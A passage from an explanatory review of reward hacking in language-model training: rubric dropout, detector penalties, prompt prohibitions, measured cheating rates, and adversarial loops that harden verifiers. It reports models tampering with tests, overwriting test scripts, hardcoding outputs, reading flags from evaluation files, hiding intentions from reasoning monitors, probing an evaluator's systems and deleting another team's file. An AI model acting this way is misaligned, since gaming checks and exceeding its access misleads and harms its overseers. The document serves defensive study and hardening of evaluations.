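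The mathematics also gives reason for caution. Yang and colleagues show that dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies every answer's expected advantage by $1-f$, before the algorithm rescales it. On average, then, exploits keep their advantage over honest answers. Dropout only adds noise, with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's result on criterion $k$ differs from the group's average. The noise is greatest for answers that owe their advantage to one heavily weighted criterion, so training may reinforce a narrow trick less reliably than a general improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition and not a proven explanation. Padding that helps with many criteria at once would get little of this noise.

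Near-duplicate criteria are another weakness. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50 percent chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the two subjects and three model sizes.

Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, and chance made a large difference in the one setting that Yang and colleagues repeated. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, removing half the criteria gave a late score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The second run therefore did not reproduce the reported 3-point gain, and Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in only one of the two pairs of runs. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model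 in science are harder to attribute to chance, but nobody has repeated those runs.

Dropout selects randomly from the rubric's existing criteria, so it also can't reward a quality, such as concision, that none of them covers. The stronger judge in these experiments graded with rubrics too, so its scores can't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the answers that dropout produced.

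## Does punishing or forbidding cheating itself work?

Rubrics and reward models measure how good an answer is, so they discourage cheating only when it makes the answer look worse. Designers can also target cheating directly, by cutting the reward when a detector flags an answer or by forbidding cheating in the prompt. In recent experiments, detector penalties worked well when they removed most of the reward gained by cheating. Prompt rules often reduced cheating but seldom ended it, and one stopped working when training rewarded breaking it.

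### A penalty for changing the files

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty in a setting where cheating is easy to define. A model has to reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once. It writes its answer in one program file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the test. The researchers checked each answer against the original puzzle to see which passes were genuine.

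They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and first trained it on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 percent contained cheats. Reinforcement learning without a penalty then raised its cheating rate to 96 percent. The penalised version used the reward

$$R'=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer passes and is correct}\\ 1-p & \text{if it passes by cheating}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

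with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The penalties brought cheating below 20 percent, and larger ones worked better. The model also kept improving at the puzzles.

Even under the largest penalty, a cheat earned 0.25, more than the zero for an honest failure. The penalty probably worked because the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before training, the model ended up solving about 78 percent of the puzzles, so honest work could earn more on average than a penalised cheat. On much harder puzzles, the same penalty would have deterred cheating less.

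The detector for this penalty can be simple. Every cheat in Countdown-Code changes something the model should have left alone, so the designer can catch it by comparing the files before and after, without knowing the right answer.

The penalty also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems, where the model cheated differently, by writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. As the penalty increased, the share of solutions passing those tests that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The HumanEval share was 3% before any of this training, so the penalty prevented much of the spread of cheating, but not all of it.

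### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tried a wider range of penalties. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on competition programming problems, with a prompt that permitted shortcuts. An answer earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight $\lambda$ times a detector's score between 0 and 1. Some training problems had wrong tests, which only a shortcut could pass. The table shows results on new problems with correct tests.

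| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Cheating, as a share of passing answers | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

With a weight of 0.5, a cheat still earns at least 0.5 however certain the detector is, while an honest failure earns nothing. At this weight, the penalty made almost no difference. With a weight of 1, a cheat that the detector recognises with near certainty earns about as much as a failure, so only an honest success earns a clearly higher reward. Training at this weight took longer to have its full effect. In six runs that Jiang and colleagues continued to step 360, cheating disappeared over the last 100 steps. With a different detector and the same weight, about half of the passing answers were still cheats at that stage.

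In a separate test on the larger Qwen3-14B, a penalty weight of 10 cut the share of passing answers that cheated from 95.9 to 4.0 percent. Honest passing answers became several times more common in these experiments, though large penalties can make a model give up on hard tasks if the detector often flags honest work.

How a designer applies the penalty also affects its size. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let small models overwrite the function that ran their tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. As a detector, Wu and Tang measured how strongly the model's internal activity on each answer resembled its activity on sentences about taking shortcuts. They converted this to a score $z$, which gives the number of standard deviations above the average for the group of answers. If $z$ was above zero, they changed the reward $r$ in one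 of two ways:

$$r' = r-\alpha z \qquad\text{or}\qquad r' = r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right)$$

The table gives the reward for a successful cheat with $z=1$ and the cheating rate Wu and Tang measured after training Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters.

| Penalty | Reward for the cheat | Cheating rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Subtraction, $\alpha=2$ | 1.5 | 64.8% |
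| Multiplication, $\alpha=1$ | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Multiplication, $\alpha=2$ | −1.62 | 24.9% |

An honest answer that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. Only the last of the three penalties makes this cheat worth less than that, and it is the only one that worked well. The middle rows don't follow the calculation exactly because real cheats had a range of scores. The model trained with the last penalty solved 12.0 percent of new LeetCode problems when it couldn't touch the tests. A model trained without a penalty solved 1.2 percent, and one that never had access to the tests in training solved 15.2 percent.

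A quarter of the answers still cheated. One possible reason is that $z$ compares each answer with the rest of its group. If every answer in a group cheats, some still score below average and receive no penalty.

### Which mistakes a detector can afford

A December 2025 benchmark of training interventions, which Jiang and colleagues cite, compared detectors of different accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without any intervention, the model ended up cheating 79 percent of the time. The researchers then added a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, whenever a detector flagged cheating. They ran each version three times.

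With a perfect detector, cheating stayed at about zero, and the model became slightly better at programming than one trained without the loophole. When the researchers randomly flipped 10 percent of the detector's labels, one of the three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15 percent. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, prevented cheating in all three runs even though it was only 80 percent accurate.

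Accuracy counts missed cheats and false alarms equally, but missed cheats raise the average reward for cheating, while false alarms lower it for honest work. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a flag subtracts 1, and the detector makes random errors 10 percent of the time. A cheat earns 0 when the detector flags it and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.1. An honest failure earns 0, or −1 after a false alarm, for an average of −0.1. Cheating is therefore still the better choice on a problem the model can't solve. If the detector missed no cheats but raised as many false alarms, a cheat would earn 0, still slightly more than an honest failure. A penalty above 1.25 would make honest failure the better choice in both cases.

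A language model used as the detector caught about 85 to 95 percent of cheats, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50 percent because it flagged so much honest work. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection against cheating, but the model being trained learned noticeably less programming. In this kind of training, a penalty applies to the whole answer, so a false alarm discourages whatever was good about it.

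The researchers tried discarding answers that the detector flagged instead of penalising them. This did less damage to learning when the detector was inaccurate, but the model learned to cheat in more of the runs. Even with a perfect detector, the final cheating rate rose to 0.9 percent. The detector removed successful cheats, but failed attempts to cheat stayed in the training data and became more common.

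Jiang and colleagues found a related problem: detectors trained only on successful cheats learn to treat failed attempts as honest. An attempt fails, for example, when a coding agent deletes one failing test but gets no reward because another test still fails. In their test set of problems with editable tests, only 333 of 2,478 attempts to cheat succeeded. They measured how often a detector scored a random cheating attempt higher than a random honest attempt at the same problem. Detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 96 percent of the time. The same kinds of detector trained only on successes did so between 13 and 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The gap was much smaller on problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests.

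### Using the detector in the reward or in the loss

Wu and Tang argue that in training that compares answers within a group, a penalty has to be applied before the comparison. In the earlier example of 16 answers, the three that passed honestly and the one that passed by tampering each had an advantage of about 1.7. Reducing the cheating answer's reward to 0 before the comparison lowers its advantage to about −0.5 and raises that of the three honest answers to about 2.1. A deduction made after the comparison would change only the cheating answer's advantage. Wu and Tang did not test the two orders against each other.

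A larger difference is between adding a penalty to the reward and adding it to the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm lowers by adjusting the model's weights. When the detector's score is part of the reward, the algorithm uses only the score's value and makes answers with low rewards less likely. When the score is part of the loss, the algorithm calculates how each weight affects the score and changes the weights to lower it directly. This can make the model cheat less, but it can also change the internal activity that the detector reads without changing the model's behavior.

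Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared the two approaches in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on programming problems with a test system that had known loopholes. The detectors read the model's internal activity. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could train them before GPT-OSS-20B began to cheat because they used examples of cheating written by another model, and they kept the detectors fixed from then on.

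For the reward version, they scored each token $t$ as

$$\tilde r_t = F+\begin{cases}-4 & \text{if the detector flags the token}\\ 4 & \text{if it doesn't, the answer passes and the answer isn't flagged}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $F$ is a small reward for correct formatting. The detector flags an answer if at least 20 of its tokens have high scores. A flagged answer therefore loses its reward for passing, and the passages where the cheating takes place incur an additional penalty. This targets the penalty more precisely than a deduction from the whole answer.

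They ran each version three times with different random seeds, for twice as long as the model had originally taken to learn to cheat.

| How the detector was used | Runs | Outcome after 720 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the reward, two detectors | 6 | Cheating stayed near zero in all six |
| In the loss, four detectors | 12 | Cheating returned in ten |

Models trained with the reward version also solved more new problems honestly than models trained without a detector. One of the two successful detectors, a simple linear probe, did about as well as the more elaborate detector the paper introduces.

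Ustaomeroglu and Qu then gave the trained models 278 known examples of cheating to read. After training with the reward version, both detectors still flagged nearly all of them. After training with the loss version, no detector flagged any, including in the two runs where cheating had stayed low. In the other ten runs, a designer who relied on the detector would have had no warning of the cheating.

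The comparison is imperfect. Each loss penalty had a single fixed weight, and a penalty with a different weight might have lasted longer. The rules that counted cheating also looked for known exploits in the final answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the main detector to steer a trained model away from cheating as it wrote. Exploits of the test system disappeared, but some answers still contained hardcoded outputs. The reward version also failed with a third, cruder detector, which flagged ordinary text. The reward fell to zero by step 90, and the researchers stopped the run.

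Detectors can also check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Earlier work that Khalifa and colleagues cite has shown that penalising the model for what a detector finds there can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

### Forbidding cheating during training

GPT-OSS-20B learned to cheat even though its instructions forbade it. Every problem began with a message that described three ways to exploit the test system, called them undesirable and told the model to solve problems normally. The model almost always complied before reinforcement learning, but after 360 steps in which the exploits earned reward, it used them on 24 of 64 problems.

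Jiang and colleagues ran nearly the reverse experiment. Their prompt permitted shortcuts, but the penalty meant that taking them no longer increased reward, and the model mostly stopped using them. In both experiments, behaviour moved towards what was rewarded and away from what was written in the prompt. This follows from how reinforcement learning works, since a sentence in the prompt affects which answers the model produces at first but doesn't change the reward for them.

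A prohibition can still matter if it keeps the model from trying the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues tried a milder and a stricter instruction not to modify the tests, adding each to the training prompts of the model that had seen cheating examples. Both suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did. But the share of puzzles the model really solved settled near 40 percent with the milder instruction and fell to zero with the stricter one. Judged only on cheating, the stricter prompt would have ranked among the best interventions.

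### Telling a trained model not to cheat

Developers and users more often rely on written rules when they give a trained model a task. By mid-2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented frontier models tampering with tests. Later that year, the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* gave models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification. A model that follows the specification must fail these tests, so any model that passes them has cheated. Khalifa and colleagues report that frontier models cheated on up to 76 percent of the more realistic tasks.

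*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) varied the prohibition on cheating. It tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string called a flag. With the ordinary prompt, all but one of the models cheated at least once, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the evaluation system's own files. On average, models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

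One version of the prompt added that the model must solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the flag or the solution. A harsher version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Under the harshest wording, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the warning.

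The overall fall is large and rests on about 500 runs for each prompt. The four increases are weaker evidence because each model had only 23 runs under each prompt, so one or two extra cheats could be chance. The study's 1,518 runs work out at one per combination of model, challenge and prompt.

The kind of cheating also changed, with models searching the web less and probing the evaluation system more. This resembles the switch to similar exploits that follows when a designer penalises only one of them. Listing more behaviours in the prompt would not make them impossible.

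### How often current models cheat

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results from cybersecurity challenges in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 percent, as 茄子 reported in *最新安全评估报告* (2026).

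These rates include only attempts that a language-model monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher. AISI also reviews the runs by hand and knows of no successful cheat in the capability results it has published. In one case, a set-up mistake had made a challenge impossible, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

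Some of the cheating may come from misunderstanding the rules. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. A clearer rule might help in those cases. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, so knowing the rule was not enough to stop it.

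AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of how companies train their models have a large influence. Results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, fit this view. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The table shows some of the tracker's results as of early December 2026.

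| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The GPT and Gemini 4 figures come from Gray Swan's own page, the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure from Faisal, and the Claude and Grok figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

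All these models faced the same scenarios, so the instructions can't explain why their rates range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. Differences in the companies' training probably explain it, but the tracker doesn't show which methods they used, so the low rates aren't evidence for detector penalties in particular. The rates also aren't directly comparable to AISI's, because AISI's challenges were difficult and called for hacking within limits, while Gray Swan's tasks resemble everyday work. A model that rarely cheats on everyday work may cheat more often on a task it can't complete honestly.

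## How is a reward written and tested adversarially?

A detector or a prohibition covers only the kinds of cheating that someone thought to include. Designers can look for other kinds before training starts by attacking the reward themselves or having a model attack it. But when Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert users of reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

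### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Booth and colleagues studied this habit in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. A reward for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

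The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. They then repeated the experiment with a different discount factor. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. With one reward, agents avoided hunger for about 94,000 steps of a training run at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. A reward that did well in trials may owe its success to the settings the designer happened to use, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

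They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the game. In 53 percent of cases, the policy that scored best on the submitted reward was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, so a designer who ran only a few trials could easily have missed the fault.

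The main cause was that people rated how good each state was without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Walking there without becoming thirsty earns 2.7, ten meals earn 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The round trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns about 0.3 per step. The designer could have found the flaw by asking which behaviour would score highest.

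### Ten proposals from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed ten defences against reward hacking. The table lists the eight for which the paper also named a weakness.

| Proposal | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward function | A second agent looks for cases that the learner rates highly and people don't | It has to be more powerful than the learner |
| Careful engineering | Designers test or formally verify the code and isolate the agent from its reward | Some bugs will remain |
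| Reward capping | Designers limit the highest possible reward | A cleaning robot can still close its eyes to avoid seeing dirt |
| Counterexample resistance | Designers train a learned reward on inputs meant to fool it | Such inputs are only one kind of reward hacking |
| Multiple rewards | Designers combine several proxies | One behaviour may fool them all |
| Reward pretraining | Designers fix a learned reward in advance, so the agent can't influence it | The reward can't learn from later mistakes |
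| Variable indifference | The agent has no incentive to influence certain things, such as its reward function | Designers may pick the wrong variables |
| Trip wires | Designers plant a weakness and stop the agent if it exploits it | A capable agent may recognise the trap |

The paper also suggested penalising an agent for planning to overwrite its reward, since a penalty after the overwriting would come too late. The last proposal was to keep the agent from learning how its reward is produced.

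Researchers have since tried several of these ideas, including capped rewards for GPU kernels and ensembles of reward models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on the idea of trip wires by adding known weaknesses to command-line tasks, so that a program can flag any agent that uses one, with no need for a judge's opinion. An earlier project planted a hidden file containing the solution and flagged any agent that read it.

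### An audit of 1,968 tasks

An agent can hack a verifier even when it can't see the verifier's code. Zhong and colleagues took 1,968 command-line tasks for agents from five benchmarks and told three leading models to pass each one without solving it. The models couldn't see the verifier's code, but they hacked 323 tasks, or 16 percent. A judge model separated these hacks from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand.

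Zeng and colleagues, including most of the same researchers, later revised the count to 409 of 1,860 tasks (22 percent). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the number of hackable tasks rose from 13 to 47 out of 89.

Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses. One task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display, and by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. Patching one of these exploits leaves the other two available, so Zhong and colleagues attack the task again after every patch.

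### How the hacker-fixer loop works

In one system, a hacker attacks the verifier, a fixer patches it, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. Before the first attack, the solver tries the original task up to four times, and the system leaves out any task the solver never passes. In each round, the hacker has up to three attempts and can read summaries of its failed ones. If all three fail, the loop stops. The fixer can report that a supposed attack was a legitimate solution. If the solver fails after a patch, the system discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong. The loop runs for up to ten rounds, not counting rounds in which a fixer only imports patches from other tasks.

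The hacker can read the verifier's code, although the agents it is preparing for cannot. This helps it find attacks that would otherwise take a lucky guess. On one KernelBench task, a hacker that had read the code found the reference program in memory and slowed it down with extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code did not find this trick in 49 attempts.

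Fixers also share general patches through a common pool, so they don't have to solve the same problem again for every task. The final verifier for one KernelBench task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

### KernelBench: no attacks and no honest solutions

The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. To test whether the patches would stop a stronger attacker, Zhong and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the verifier on one KernelBench task, multiplying two square matrices. The benchmark's basic tasks all use the same verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attempts based on 15 published exploits and 49 with no hints. The researchers ran the same attempts through each version of the verifier.

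| Verifier | Published exploits that worked | Unhinted attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Before it was relaxed, the final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. A fixer had disabled a part of Python needed by the standard function for compiling custom GPU code, which the task's instructions recommend. To save time, the researchers had used the benchmark's reference program as the solver, and it still passed because it never calls that function.

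The loop briefly corrected itself in round 11, when the fixer happened to test a custom program, saw it fail and narrowed the patch. The verifier then accepted 94 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions. It accepted only 22 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, because a second patch broke programs written in a style that Opus tended to use. In the next two rounds the fixer imported the broad patch again from the shared pool, so sharing patches between tasks can also spread faulty ones.

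After the run, the researchers showed a fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, and the researchers made the same change to earlier versions. In the final version, the change let the honest solutions pass again without letting any attack through, but in the round 5 version it also let most of the unhinted attacks back in.

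The attacking programs probably used some of the same functions as the honest ones, so the broad patch had been stopping both. By round 8 the verifier had other defences against the attacks and no longer depended on that patch. The 0 percent attack rate at round 5 was therefore misleading, and a designer has to measure attacks and honest solutions on the same version of the verifier.

Letting the hacker read the code made a large difference. Without code access or shared patches, the hacker ran out of new attacks after two rounds, and 52 percent of the published exploits still worked. Code access alone reduced that to 2 percent, and shared patches alone reduced it to 6 percent.

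### Terminal Bench: a smaller gain at a higher price

The loop worked less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which vary much more than KernelBench's. The success rate of published exploits fell from 50 to 39 percent, and that of unhinted attacks from 39 to 17 percent. Honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76.1 percent of the time before hardening and 65.2 percent afterwards.

The next table compares versions of the loop. Its figures for the original tasks combine three sets of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

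| Version of the loop | Published exploits | Unhinted attacks | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Shared patches only | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Access to the code only | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Both | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

The version that stopped the most attacks also rejected the most honest work, even though a language model had solved each task honestly before the system accepted a patch. One success shows only that at least one honest method still works. In a task about repairing a statistical program, for example, the fixer compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This caught programs that merely reported success, but it also rejected solutions that legitimately changed the calculation.

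People devised all eight published exploits, which attack the machinery around the tests. In the most successful one, a background program waits for the test script to appear and overwrites it. This worked 87 percent of the time before hardening and 73 percent afterwards. The hacker never tried attacks of this kind when it couldn't read the code. Zhong and colleagues think the fixers' extra scripts gave such attacks more to hijack, which would explain why the published exploits became slightly more successful overall.

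Some tasks can't be fixed by patching the verifier. One asks the agent to shred a file, which means overwriting its contents several times before deleting it. The task runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so the verifier can't distinguish a shredded file from one that was only deleted. The designer would have to change the environment to make the difference visible.

### Moving the verifier and testing each patch

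Zeng and colleagues first moved the verifier to a separate environment and copied only the agent's expected output into it, so a background program left behind by the agent can't reach the tests. They also replaced the single honest attempt with three checks on each patch. A reviewer rejects patches that change what the task requires, the system replays known honest solutions, and a solver attempts the task from scratch without seeing those solutions.

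They hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks with a small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and attacked them with Claude Opus 5.

| Verifier | Published exploits | Unhinted attacks | Attacks by a model that can read the code | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate environment and loop | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
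| The same, without the three checks | 4.9% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits without hurting honest solutions. With the three checks, a few more attacks succeeded, but the pass rate for honest solutions was 20 percentage points higher. Each check can catch faults that the others miss. In one task, a patch passed the replay of all 11 known solutions, but the fresh attempt revealed that it blocked a file that a new honest solution needed.

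Repeated attacks also led to stronger repairs. In one programming task, the hacker disabled the function that compared answers with the expected values. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. The fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests, and the hacker turned to inventing answers for the test cases, skipping tests and ending the program early. By the end, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to hack the task, even with access to the code. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version that a fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a collection of attacks.

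Across all the tasks, attackers that could read the code still succeeded 63.1 percent of the time. Agents don't normally have that access, but a policy in training receives rewards for many attempts and may learn a lot about the verifier from them. Neither group trained a model on the hardened tasks, so it isn't known how much of the protection would survive training.

### Running each new check on good and bad work

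A judge's opinion is poor evidence that a patch works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied 49 programming tasks with known correct solutions. When a language model wrote new tests to block exploits, 61.9 percent of the tests rejected the correct solution. In one experiment, a judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

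Supposed exploits need checking as well. When the attacker couldn't see the correct solution, 31 percent of its passing "exploits" were the correct solution. A patch that blocked one of those would penalise what the designer wants. Each new check should therefore run on a known good solution, which must pass, and on the exploit, which must fail.

The number of weaknesses found also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 could exploit 22.4 percent of Rajan's tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 57.8 percent. Both had part of the correct solution, and without it Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 32 percent. A report that no exploits were found is therefore only informative if it names the model that looked for them.

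Careful repair by people doesn't remove every weakness either. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, but Rajan then found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.1 did much better, with exploits for 2 of 62 tasks.

Rajan also tested verifiers without an attacker, by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and checking that the verifier rejected them. The verifiers for five of 40 scientific tasks accepted damaged outputs. One accepted tables missing their most important values, because it checked only the number of rows and each table's minimum. Attacking models had not found any of these five faults.

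*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers directly before any model trains on them. Some developers also keep checking during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading code in a separate environment and giving no reward when a judge confirms a hack. Other judges examine tasks that no attempt has solved to see whether they are difficult or broken, and check whether hidden tests require something the instructions never mentioned.

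### Training an attacker and an auditor together

When the reward comes from a learned model, there may be no code to patch. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector alongside an attacker. The attacker, a language model, learns to maximise

$$R(x,y)+\lambda\log A(x,y)$$

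Here $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. The attacker therefore earns most from answers that score highly and also fool the auditor. (A KL penalty keeps its answers from turning into gibberish.)

The auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to distinguish answers that people preferred from the attacker's high-scoring answers. After a warm-up period, it trains only when it has been failing to detect the attacker's answers, so that neither gets too far ahead. Its training also includes old attacks that were hard for it to detect.

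Beigi and colleagues then freeze the auditor and train a new policy with the reward

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strict the auditor is. In one test, the reward model gave almost the same average score to genuine answers (0.91) and exploits (0.89). The auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a typical genuine answer would keep a reward of about 0.72 and a typical exploit about 0.04.

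The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means cheating on programming tests. The third column shows an alternative in which the researchers retrained the reward model using the attacker's answers.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor | Before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
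| Sycophancy | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% | 34.1% |
| Answer length, in tokens | 341 | 184 | 157 | 142 |
| Gaming | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% | 3.8% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking without making the model worse at programming, though it wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of genuine answers. When the researchers raised $\gamma$ beyond 2 or 3, depending on the task, hacking kept falling but the quality of honest work fell too.

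An auditor mainly detects the kinds of exploit it was trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy could recognise length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from gaming was close to chance. The auditor is also frozen, so it can't adapt if the new policy finds a way around it. Gaming remained almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

### Repairing a rubric before training

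*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar attack on written rubrics, but changes the reward itself. The system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model for one question. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion and still has a serious defect. A quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

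In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. Testing and repair stop after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change.

Yang and colleagues tested each rubric by using it to choose the better of two answers. Accuracy was 70.1 percent with the original rubrics, 77.1 percent with RubricArmor's, and 74.0 percent with the best rival method. When they trained three small models with the rubrics, RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, although many of the leads were small and another language model did the scoring.

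The method works well only when the attacker writes a complete bad answer. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7 percent, and the repaired rubrics did worse than the originals on one set of difficult conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects were penalising valid answers. With the full method, rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average in one test, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

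RubricArmor protects against over-restriction less well than Zeng and colleagues' method does. A reviewer reads the new criteria, but the system doesn't check that a known good answer still passes. If the quality judge mistakes an unusual but valid answer for a defective one, the repair can build that mistake into the reward. However, a person can read the repaired rubric to find and remove a bad criterion, whereas the auditor's mistakes are hidden in a network's weights.

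### A worked example: support tickets

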